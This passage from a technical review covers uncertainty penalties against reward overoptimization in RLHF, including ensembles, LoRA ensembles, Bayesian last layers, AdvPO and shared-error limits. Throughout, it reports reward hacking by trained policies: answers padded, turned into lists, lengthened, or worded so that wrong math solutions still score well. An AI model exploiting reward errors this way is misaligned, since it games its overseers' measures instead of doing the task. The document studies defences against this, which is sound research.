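|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Contested | 3, 3, 3, −1, −1 | 1.4 | −1 | −0.52 |
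| Bad, but overrated by every member | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

The scores for the contested response have a variance of 3.84, so the penalty is 1.92. The mean ranks the contested response above the familiar one, and the other two rules reverse that order. All three rules rank the bad response first, because the ensemble members make the same mistake on it and their scores have a variance of only 0.004.

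The right λ depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the contested response would fall to −4.88 with the same λ. A penalty on the standard deviation avoids this problem because it doubles along with the mean. The worst-case rule has no weight to tune, but it becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of three lies on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of five 1.16, and the lowest of ten 1.54.

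### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from a single problem. Let p be the distribution of plausible rewards for one response, for example the K member scores with equal weight. An adversary replaces p with a distribution Q that makes the expected reward as low as possible, but pays for moving away from p:

effective reward = minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

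To solve this, define a distribution Q\* that shifts p toward low rewards:

Q\*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[ exp(−r/β) ]

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = −β log( Q\*(r) / p(r) ) − β log C. Substituting this for r in the adversary's objective leaves

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = −β log C + β · KL(Q ‖ Q\*)

The last term is never negative and equals zero when Q = Q\*. The minimum is therefore

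effective reward = −β log E_p[ exp(−r/β) ]

When β is very large, any change to p costs too much, and the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, changes become free, the adversary puts all its weight on the lowest score, and the result is the worst-case rule. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then E_p[ exp(−r/β) ] = exp( −μ/β + σ²/(2β²) ), and the effective reward is exactly

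μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the mean-minus-variance rule with λ = 1/(2β), so λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1. Hahami and colleagues use the KL coefficient of the policy objective as the adversary's β, leaving one fewer setting to tune. They call this a simplification because the policy's distance from the reference model and the adversary's freedom are separate matters.

The five contested scores are far from normally distributed, and the example shows how much that matters:

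| β | Exact effective reward | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| 1 | −0.11 | −0.52 |
| 0.1 | −0.91 | −17.8 |

The exact formula never goes below the lowest member score, here −1. The normal approximation has no such floor, and with β = 0.1 it gives a reward far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as a default, because a handful of members is too few to estimate much about the distribution beyond its mean and variance. With a small KL coefficient, however, the approximation gives an extreme penalty unless λ is chosen separately.

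Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic formula, β log E_p[ exp(r/β) ], by averaging over the unknown reward with no adversary. For β = 1, it raises the contested response's score from 1.4 to 2.5. The pessimistic derivation therefore does not show that caution is the only reasonable response to uncertainty. The penalty comes from the decision to guard against errors that a policy would exploit.

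### Why five members give a rough variance

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members. When the true variance is 1, the estimate falls between about 0.1 and 2.8 in 95% of cases, which gives a penalty between 0.06 and 1.4 at λ = 0.5. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take 201 members. The choice of divisor also matters with so few members. Hahami and colleagues divide by K − 1 instead of K, which corrects a downward bias and would change the contested response's score from −0.52 to −1.0.

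Optimization makes these errors worse than random noise. Among responses with the same true uncertainty, the policy favors those that all five members happen to score similarly high. The estimated variance for these responses is too low, so the penalty is too small. The same selection effect makes a single reward model's highest scores unreliable.

More members make the variance more precise but do not remove the errors they share.

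### Missing data and disagreement among labelers

An uncertainty penalty should increase with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and not with disagreement among labelers. Suppose 1,000 labelers compare two summaries and split evenly. The probability of preferring either one is then within about 3 percentage points of 50%, so every ensemble member should give the two summaries nearly equal rewards. Epistemic uncertainty is low, even though the labelers disagree as much as possible. If only one labeler had compared the summaries, there would be no disagreement, but epistemic uncertainty would be high.

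*RewardUQ* sets out the standard way to separate the two. Let pᵢ be the probability that member i gives to the first summary winning. The variance of the label then has two parts:

total variance = variance of the pᵢ across members + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The variance of the predictions across ensemble members is the epistemic part of the total variance, and the rest is the randomness that the members predict in the labels. If all five members predict 50%, the total is 0.25 and none of it is epistemic. If they predict 90%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 10%, the total is still 0.25, but 0.128 of it is epistemic. More labels should reduce the epistemic part by bringing the members' predictions closer together.

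A penalty on labeler disagreement would instead steer the policy away from divisive answers, even where the data measure the average preference accurately. Collecting more labels would not remove this penalty. It would also not protect against a response whose reward is high because it won one comparison by chance.

### Making the members disagree

Ensembles are useful only if their members make different mistakes. Changing the fine-tuning seed varies the output layer and the order of the data, but all members start from the same pretrained features. Eisenstein and colleagues also varied the pretraining seed, which produces more diverse members but requires pretraining the language model several times. Even when all members are fine-tuned from one pretrained model, five reward models with 7 billion parameters each take up about 70 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, in addition to the policy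 and reference model.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the memory needed for an ensemble of reward models. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the correction has about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W. All ensemble members can share W and differ only in their corrections.

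In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA members trained this way were too similar. They therefore stack the members' A matrices into one large matrix and add a term to the training objective that raises its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, relative to its size. If all members learn the same A, the stack has no higher rank than one member's matrix. The nuclear norm is a smooth substitute for rank, so raising it pushes the members to use different directions. The five-member ensemble trains 1.25% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, though computing the singular values slows training.

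On a dataset of helpful dialogue, the diverse ensemble predicted 72.0% of human preferences correctly, compared with 71.0% for an ordinary LoRA ensemble and 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model. It also had the lowest expected calibration error, at 0.485, compared with 0.496 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.515 for the single model. This measure groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Values near 0.5 are very poor, so the diversity term improved calibration slightly but left the model poorly calibrated.

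As the policy moved away from the reference model, the uncertainty of an ordinary LoRA ensemble rose steeply up to a KL divergence of about 50, which made good responses hard to tell from those of overoptimized policies. The diverse ensemble's uncertainty rose gradually. Zhai and colleagues trained a summarization policy against the diverse ensemble with and without a penalty on the standard deviation. Optimizing the mean alone still led to overoptimization, which the penalty prevented in their runs. The penalty also lowered the proxy reward, and they acknowledge that it may discourage good responses that are merely unusual.

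Ensemble members can use even less compute by sharing the entire network except for the output layer, or head. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, train three linear heads on one shared network and use the lowest of their scores. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way matched the gold reward reached with three separate reward models and avoided the decline seen with a single model. The shared network needed only one pass over the preference data, while they trained each separate model for three.

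Linear heads can disagree only to a limited extent, however. If the features stay fixed, the Bradley-Terry loss is convex, and long training brings the heads together in every direction that the comparisons cover. In other directions, the heads keep their random initial differences. This is the right pattern for epistemic uncertainty, but the size of the disagreement depends on how the heads were initialized. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work on summarization that found only a weak relationship between uncertainty from a shared network and the reward model's actual errors. They suggest that their better result comes from using more open-ended questions, which is plausible but untested.

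### Uncertainty from the last layer

A single reward model can supply an uncertainty estimate if developers treat its final layer as a linear model, with weights θ and the layer's inputs as the features φ(y). A Bayesian last layer replaces the single best θ with a normal distribution of plausible weights. The uncertainty of a reward is then

u(y) = √( φ(y)ᵀ M⁻¹ φ(y) ), where M = c·I + Σ z·zᵀ

This penalty is nearly the same as the one Zhu and colleagues derive, but it uses learned features instead of known ones. In both, each comparison contributes the difference z between its two responses' features. The constant c reflects how large the weights could plausibly be. The full version gives more weight to comparisons in which the model assigns the two responses similar rewards.

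Suppose there are two features, c is 1, and the data contain 99 comparisons that differ by 1 in the first feature and none that differ in the second. Then M has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A response with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1, one with (0, 1) has 1, and one with (0, 3) has 3. The uncertainty grows without limit as a response's features move further in an untested direction. But it depends only on the features, so if the network gives a strange response the same features as an ordinary one, the uncertainty stays small.

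Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, build their method, AdvPO, on a similar estimate. They do not penalize each response separately. Instead, they let an adversary choose one set of weights from an ellipsoid around the trained weights, and that choice applies to all responses. Let g be the policy's average features minus those of a set of reference responses, for which they use the preferred responses in the data. The adversary's problem has an exact solution, which turns the policy objective into

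maximize over π: θ̂·g − f · √( gᵀ M⁻¹ g ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where f sets the size of the ellipsoid. This penalty can never exceed the average of separate penalties on the same differences. If the policy produces two responses whose features deviate from the reference by equal amounts in opposite directions, separate penalties reduce both rewards. In AdvPO the deviations cancel, because any weights that lower one reward raise the other.

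AdvPO's matrix M adds up φ(y)·φ(y)ᵀ for individual responses, not for the differences between compared responses. A feature that both responses in every pair share therefore counts as well covered, even though the comparisons provide no information about its weight. The feature cancels against the reference responses if the policy's responses also have it, but if they don't, the penalty is too small. The error bound behind the method also assumes an infinitely wide network and includes an unspecified constant. In practice, Zhang and colleagues choose the ellipsoid's size by trying several values.

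The test of the estimate used 7-billion-parameter policies trained with PPO, without a KL penalty, and compared the proxy reward with that of a 13-billion-parameter gold model. The last-layer uncertainty rose as the gap between the two rewards widened. On summarization, the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, chosen to match the method's total size, did not rise steadily, and using five models did not help. A Gaussian process, another Bayesian method applied to the same features, gave less useful warnings on summarization because its uncertainty rose early, while the proxy and gold rewards still agreed.

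In a separate experiment with human preference data, GPT-4 compared the final models' responses, and people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or called a tie. On 100 summarization prompts, AdvPO won 75 comparisons against PPO and lost 18. Much of that advantage came from the reference responses. Against a version of PPO that also used them, AdvPO won 55 and lost 39, a difference that chance could plausibly explain. On 200 dialogue prompts, AdvPO won 35.5% of comparisons against the same version and lost 25%. Zhang and colleagues also selected the final models in a way that favored AdvPO. They chose the PPO model with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts, but for AdvPO they also avoided models whose uncertainty kept rising.

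### Learning a distribution of rewards

Sun and colleagues change the reward model itself. Their model returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the training loss averages the Bradley-Terry probability over both reward distributions:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = E[ σ_B(r₁ − r₂) ], with rᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ

Here σ_B is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. A smaller σ raises the probability of a label when the model predicts it correctly, and a larger σ raises it when the model predicts it wrongly. The model therefore learns to give high standard deviations to responses whose labels it cannot predict, including those on which labelers disagree.

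For the penalty, Sun and colleagues use the overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other recent responses. For two distributions, the overlap is

√( 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²) ) · exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)) )

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as their means move apart, so an overrated response can receive a smaller penalty than an ordinary one. If the reward distribution for the other responses has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a new response with the same distribution has an overlap of 1. A response with a mean of 5 and the same standard deviation has an overlap of only 0.04. With the penalty weight of 10 that Sun and colleagues use, the ordinary response loses 10 points and the extreme one loses 0.4. The penalty on extreme responses grows only once the policy produces them often enough to fill the comparison set.

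Their tests still gave favorable results. When they reversed a share of the training labels, the estimated uncertainty rose until about half were reversed and then fell, as a measure of label inconsistency should. It was also higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary English chat, while disagreement within a five-member ensemble hardly changed. However, the mathematics and language tests involve a change of subject, so they do not show that the estimate detects overrated answers to familiar questions.

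In PPO training, GPT-4o mini compared the policy's responses with those of GPT-4o. With a standard reward model, the win rate peaked at 49.1% after 640 steps. The three ensemble rules peaked after 896 steps, at 47.0% for the mean, 50.3% for the worst case and 47.8% for mean minus variance. The probabilistic model peaked later and higher, at 54.7% after 960 steps, but performance still fell afterward. A penalty on σ alone did worse than the overlap penalty, and a weight of 50 kept the policy from learning a stable strategy.

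The sources of uncertainty differ in cost and in how they behave away from the data:

| Source | Training | Scoring a response | Away from the preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seeds | K reward models | K model runs | Can grow, but not where members share an error |
| Pretraining seeds | K pretrained models and K reward models | K model runs | More varied members, but still the same preference data |
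| LoRA ensemble | K small corrections to one model | K model runs | Rose gradually with KL when training encouraged diversity |
| Several heads | One model | About one model run | Depends on how different the heads remain |
| Last layer | One model and a summary of the preference data | About one model run | Grows in untested directions that the features capture |
| Probabilistic model | One model with two outputs | One model run and an overlap calculation | Higher on new subjects, but can be low for extreme scores |

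### Worst-case methods without a variance

Some methods are pessimistic without computing a variance. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2025), Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues train the policy offline so that differences in its implied DPO reward match those of an explicit reward model. The reward model's differences are finite, so a response pair whose labels all agree no longer pushes the policy's log ratios toward infinity. The pessimistic version maximizes the policy's worst-case improvement over the reference model across a family of reward models.

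The substitution behind DPO shows what this version does. For a single reward function r, let π_r be the best KL-regularized policy. Its improvement over the reference model, after subtracting the KL penalty, is

β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r)

If the order of maximization and minimization can be reversed, the worst case is the reward function whose best policy is closest to the reference model. The policy therefore changes little if any plausible reward model gives the responses similar scores. The method still requires training several reward models, but these only need to score a fixed set of responses. Fisch and colleagues found it more robust than DPO to shifts in the preference labels.

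*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the direction of each policy update. Many reinforcement learning algorithms sample a group of responses to each prompt and subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward. The result is called the advantage. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so a reward error that changes the sign can make training reinforce a response it should suppress.

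With a linear final layer, the advantage of response j is Aⱼ = θ·(φⱼ − φ̄), where φ̄ is the group's average feature vector. The smallest change in θ that can flip its sign has length

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖φⱼ − φ̄‖

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − δ/Δⱼ, where δ is the size of the errors it guards against. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 1, and their features are at distances 2 and 10 from the average. Dividing advantage by distance gives Δⱼ values of 0.5 and 0.1, so with δ = 0.08 the advantages become 0.84 and 0.2. If Δⱼ is smaller than δ, the multiplier is negative and the update for that response reverses direction.

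This method needs neither an ensemble nor the preference data, which developers using someone else's reward model often lack. But it measures a response's distance from the other responses in the group, not from the preference data. If the policy's responses all drift away from that data, they can still be close to one another and keep large values of Δ. Ono and colleagues report that, in most of their summarization and instruction-following tests, the method had the highest win rate according to a gold reward model, ahead of alternatives that included AdvPO and an ensemble with a variance penalty.

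### How well calibrated the estimates are

Most of these studies judge an uncertainty estimate by the policy trained with it, which also depends on the penalty weight, the training algorithm and the choice of final model. *RewardUQ* tests the estimates directly. It compares four methods: 20 small neural-network heads on one model, an ensemble of 8 LoRA adapters, a Bayesian last layer, and a DPO model with random parts of its final features repeatedly switched off. The experiments use three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and models with up to 32 billion parameters, which are tested on RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs.

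Each method gives an interval for every reward, which is converted into lower and upper bounds on the probability that one response beats another. The predicted probabilities were usually within 10 percentage points of the observed frequencies on average, and the bounds typically missed by less than 4 points, with little difference between methods. Smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50% and were slightly overconfident when they did not. The paper also attributes the diminishing gains from larger models to overconfidence. Bound errors rose sharply for the 32-billion-parameter model with 20 heads.

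These figures are less reassuring than they look because the bound error counts only cases in which the true frequency falls outside the bounds. A method that always answered "between 0% and 100%" would score perfectly. The selection process also excluded settings with poor calibration on validation data. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. On that score, the Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but fell behind the 20 heads on one dataset.

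In *RewardUQ*, the starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the network fixed improved considerably when they started from a model already trained on 26 million preference pairs rather than a general language model. Most earlier studies started from general models, so their results may understate what uncertainty estimates can do. *RewardUQ* did not train any policies, and it averaged calibration over a fixed set of responses rather than those an optimized policy would produce.

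## How uncertainty penalties hold up under pressure

Testing an uncertainty penalty under pressure requires optimizing the policy past the point where a single reward model fails. Good calibration on a fixed set of responses does not show what happens once the policy starts exploiting the reward model's errors. The first such tests of ensembles on language models appeared in late 2023 and reached different conclusions. Work from 2026 explains much of the difference and tries penalties that do not depend on disagreement between reward models.

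### The first test, with simulated labels

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with public models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. The gold model labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Because human labelers often disagree, the researchers also made a version of the dataset with 25% of the labels reversed. Each ensemble had five reward models, which trained on identical data, including the same reversed labels, and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning.

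For best-of-n, the researchers raised n to 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many responses for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU hours. With 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, neither the worst-case rule nor the variance penalty overoptimized in this range, even when some labels were reversed. The plain mean did overoptimize with reversed labels. An ensemble achieved a final gold reward up to about 30% higher than a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when some were reversed.

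A decline could still begin beyond 8.4 nats. In the best-of-n law of Gao and colleagues, the gold reward peaks at a divergence of a²/(4b²), so halving b moves the peak to four times the divergence. A peak at 4 nats would move to 16 nats, and reaching it would take about 24 million samples per prompt. For best-of-n, postponing the decline that far is as good as preventing it, but reinforcement learning can keep going and may still reach the decline.

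The PPO results were weaker. Over 3,000 training steps without a KL penalty, the ensemble's worst-case rule and variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered gold reward considerably. For the main comparison, the researchers chose each method's KL coefficient by its final gold reward, which developers without a gold model can't do.

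Ensembles kept their advantage with larger reward models and more preference data, even in PPO runs extended to 6,000 steps in which each proxy reward model was about as large as the policy. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance across ensemble members during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance rose about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. The penalty thus kept the policy to responses that the members scored similarly. Low variance doesn't establish that those scores were accurate, because the policy was trained to keep the variance low.

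### Human labels and a less favorable verdict

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks, helpful dialogue and summarizing Reddit posts. The third task was to write news summaries consistent with the source article, and its reward came from models trained to judge whether one text supports another. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared one pretrained model.

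In best-of-n sampling, a larger T5 reward model compared the chosen responses with those of the starting policy. For Reddit summaries and the largest ensemble members, the win rates were:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Mean of five models with different pretraining | 90% |
| Mean of five models with different fine-tuning only | 87.3% |
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |

These tests applied much less pressure than those of Coste and colleagues. The largest n was 64 for summaries and 32 for dialogue, or about 3.2 and 2.5 nats.

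Penalizing disagreement added little to these gains. The plain mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the worst-case rule generally did worse than the others. The cautious rules slightly outperformed the mean only on Reddit summaries with the smaller reward models. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging out the members' individual errors.

Reinforcement learning took the policies much further from the reference model. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy to near convergence at each of several KL coefficients. With weak KL penalties, the larger T5 model's scores sometimes fell even as the training objective improved. This happened most often with single reward models, and often with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining. When the members had different pretraining, it happened only with the smallest models.

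The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. The researchers also evaluated outputs with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those preferences. Its evaluations showed more overoptimization, with win rates falling as the KL divergence grew. Ensembles still did better than single models by this measure.

The researchers then looked for specific changes in the policies' outputs. They used ensembles with different pretraining, 770 million parameters per member, and the mean as the reward:

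- In dialogue, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, among preferred and rejected responses alike. After training, about 50% of the policy's answers were lists.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the amount of text they had in common with the original post. Labelers had preferred slightly longer summaries, but the policy's were much longer than anything typical of the data.
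- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to contradict the article.

Policies trained against individual members of the ensemble changed in the same ways. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the ensemble failed to prevent these changes because its members all gave the changed outputs higher rewards.

The evidence that the members fully agreed is weaker for lists than for length. Lists rose to about 50% for only three of the five single-model policies, so the members may not all have rewarded them equally. A worst-case rule might have limited lists more than the mean did, but it could have done little to limit length, which grew substantially under every member.

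### Why reward models agree far from their data

Ensemble members tend to disagree near the decision boundary, where small differences change the predicted winner. Far from the training data, they may all extend the same pattern in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves the policy into such regions.

An invented example with summary length shows why a penalty may not help. Suppose people like longer summaries up to a point, and all the summaries that labelers compared were below it. Five reward models learn that reward rises with length L, measured in standard deviations above the average, with slopes of 0.9, 1, 1, 1 and 1.1. Their mean reward is L and the variance of their scores is 0.004·L², so with λ = 0.5 the penalized reward is

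L − 0.002·L²

At L = 4, far longer than almost any summary in the data, the penalty removes only 0.03 from a reward of 4. The penalized reward keeps rising until L = 250. Under the worst-case rule, the reward is 0.9·L, which rises without limit. The members' uncertainty grows with distance from the data, but far too slowly, because every member is built on the assumption that the trend continues.

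Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the problem affects every method that relies only on the members' scores. Leaving aside constant offsets, write member j's score for a response as

rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

where q is the true quality, c is an error that all members share, and uⱼ is the member's own error. Now imagine a second world in which the true quality is q + c and the members share no error. All the scores are the same in both worlds. No calculation on the scores can therefore reveal c, whether it uses their variance, their minimum or anything else. Detecting a shared error takes outside information, such as new human labels or a program that checks answers, or else further assumptions.

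If c and the uⱼ are independent and the ensemble has J members, then

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected variance across members = (1 − 1/J) · Var(u)

Adding members to the ensemble reduces the individual part of the error but not the shared part, c. The penalty is based on the variance across members, which does not depend on c.

Afrin and Shihab also bound the damage under best-of-n. If v is the variance of the mean's error and the errors are normally distributed, the ensemble overrates the chosen response by at most √(2v·log n) on average. With the invented values Var(c) = 0.25 and Var(u) = 1, the bound is:

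| Members | v | Variance across members | Bound at n = 64 | Bound at n = 12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

The first five members bring most of the improvement. The next 95 help much less because shared error makes up more than half of v with five members and nearly all of it with 100. This fits the small difference that Coste and colleagues found between four and five members, although they did not measure shared error.

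The bound grows slowly with n because every candidate comes from the same distribution of responses. It also holds for a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors average zero and stay within the same limits at every step. A policy that has learned to write overlong summaries breaks this condition because the reward model already overrates its typical response. We therefore can't assume that the bound will grow slowly in reinforcement learning.

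*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more favorable result, proving that gains on a proxy reward carry over to the gold reward if the two are close on the reference model's responses. It also derives how fast averaging reward models from different training runs reduces reward hacking. But averaging over even many runs doesn't remove any errors the reward models share.

### Why the two verdicts differ

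The two studies from 2023 agree more in their measurements than in their conclusions. In both, ensembles reduced overoptimization, but reinforcement learning could still cause it. Coste and colleagues emphasize that a small KL penalty was enough to stop the remaining decline, while Eisenstein and colleagues emphasize the harmful changes that remained.

Neither differences in best-of-n pressure nor differences in ensemble diversity can explain why the two studies disagree. Coste and colleagues reached the more favorable conclusion even though they used a much larger n and varied only the fine-tuning seed, which produced weaker ensembles in the other study.

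Pressure may have differed in reinforcement learning, but the published figures don't allow a comparison. Coste and colleagues trained each policy for a fixed number of steps, and most runs stayed below a reported KL divergence of 150. They estimated this divergence as half the average squared log ratio between the policy and the reference model, which matches the true KL divergence only for small changes. If the log ratio were 10 on every response, the true divergence would be 10 nats, but this estimator would give 50.

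The source of the labels is a more likely explanation. In the simulated experiment, the gold model both labeled the data and scored the results, and the added noise was random. If that model overrated long answers, longer answers would have counted as an improvement. Human labels can contain systematic preferences that a policy then exaggerates, and PaLM 2 provided a partly independent check on the result. The measurements also differed. An average gold score can stay high while half of all answers turn into lists, a change that is visible only if the lists are counted.

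Afrin and Shihab show how the choice of judge affects such comparisons. If the judge makes random errors unrelated to the ensemble's, the ensemble's shared error looks larger than it is. They correct for this by using two judges with independent errors. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the ensemble, those mistakes cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, and the shared error looks smaller than it is. This could be why less overoptimization appeared when the larger T5 model was the judge than when PaLM 2 was.

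On tasks with checkable answers, accuracy can be measured without a judge, so a decline cannot be blamed on a poor choice of judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports training a model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a reward that combined the judgments of several evaluator models. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator. Accuracy improved at first, but with extended training it fell while the combined reward continued to rise. The policy had found patterns of reasoning that most evaluators rated favorably even though the solutions were wrong. A worst-case rule might have caught the patterns that at least one evaluator rated unfavorably. The more favorable conclusion of 2023 thus holds for errors that differ between reward models, but later work has confirmed that shared errors persist.

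### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

A penalty can depend on how unusual a response is instead of on disagreement between reward models, which cannot reveal errors they share. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) builds such a penalty for best-of-n sampling with a single reward model. It adapts a reinforcement learning method that gives agents a bonus for visiting states that a neural network predicts poorly, so that poor prediction lowers the reward instead of raising it.

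The method takes the internal features T(x, y) that the reward model computes in one of its earlier layers. A second network, the predictor P, learns to reproduce these features from the same text. Its training data are responses that the language model itself wrote to a set of training problems, without any labels. The uncertainty estimate is the prediction error:

u(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

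The error should be small for responses like those in the predictor's training data and larger for others. Best-of-n then rescales r̂ and u to have the same spread and ranks the responses by r̂ − λ·u.

The researchers tested this with a Llama 3.2 model of 3 billion parameters and an openly available reward model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K and then also applied it to MATH-500, which has harder math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. They raised n to 512, about 5.2 nats. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n for each rule and at n = 512:

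| Selection rule | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best n | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combined rule was more accurate at n = 512 than the reward model alone was at its best n. In Yu and colleagues' figures, the rule's accuracy fell 1.5 points from its peak, although they describe it as rising steadily with n. The reward model alone lost 7.7 points.

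On the harder tasks, the penalty did better without the reward model. On BIG-Bench Hard, selecting by reward alone brought accuracy close to zero, and adding the penalty recovered only half of what the penalty achieved alone. A fixed λ cannot prevent this. If the reward model is wrong about most of the candidates, its score should get a weight close to zero, but finding that out requires correct answers for comparison.

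Part of the gain comes from the format of the answers. The prompt asked for the final number after a particular marker, and the reward model often gave higher scores to long explanations that left it out. The penalty favored responses that followed the instructions, because most of the predictor's training responses did. Avoiding such errors is useful but easier than recognizing a fluent, correctly formatted solution that is wrong.

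The penalty's benefit depended heavily on which features the predictor learned to imitate. When it imitated a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model, the penalty did not raise peak accuracy above that of the reward alone at any weight. Predictors with the reward model's full architecture had about half the prediction error of simpler ones but gave slightly lower accuracy at the largest n. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger predictors' ability to also reproduce the features of unusual responses, for which the error should have been high.

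### How close this comes to a support test

Used alone, the penalty selects the most typical of n responses, regardless of reward. Developers could turn it into a support constraint by discarding every response with u above a threshold and choosing the one with the highest reward from the rest. Subtracting λ·u from the reward is a softer version of the same test, since a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

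The test measures support under the model that writes the responses. Yu and colleagues treat that model's outputs as a stand-in for the reward model's training data, but labelers may have compared quite different responses. An ordinary output can therefore have a small u even if the preference data contain nothing like it. A rare response gets a large penalty even if its reward is accurate.

Combining the penalty with chi-squared regularization, which also discourages unlikely outputs, gave about the same stability on GSM8K as the penalty alone, as one would expect if both exclude mostly the same responses.

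In their theoretical analysis of the method, Yu and colleagues represent each response by a feature vector and assume that the predictor's training data cover only some directions of the feature space. The learned reward is exactly right in those directions but spurious in all others, because the true reward does not depend on them. They prove for simple networks that the prediction error approximates how far a response extends into the uncovered directions. If λ is large enough, the penalized reward therefore exceeds the true reward by at most a small amount, as the penalty guarantee requires.

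Let ρ be the standard deviation of the spurious part of the learned reward divided by that of the true reward. If the features are normally distributed, ordinary best-of-n achieves a fraction

1 / √(1 + ρ²)

of the true reward that perfect selection would achieve. For ρ = 1 this is 71%, whatever the value of n. With the penalty, the fraction approaches 100% as n grows.

This result supports the penalty but does not explain the decline it was meant to prevent. In this model, ordinary best-of-n obtains 71% of the best available reward. Since the best available reward rises with n, ordinary best-of-n never gets worse, just as with the random noise that Gao and colleagues considered. In the experiment, however, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 71.5%. The theory also assumes there are no shared errors on familiar responses, where the penalty would be small even though the reward was wrong.

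### Calibrated intervals without a pressure test

Best-of-n chooses among finished responses, but in reinforcement learning an unreliable reward also changes the policy. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to limit this effect in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm. GRPO calculates a response's advantage by subtracting its group's mean reward μ from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation s of the group's rewards.

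In their example, a good, brief answer gets a reward of 8, and a padded answer that ignores the request for brevity gets 20. The average reward in the group of four answers is 9. The good answer therefore has an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one has +1.66, so training slightly suppresses the good answer and strongly promotes the bad one.

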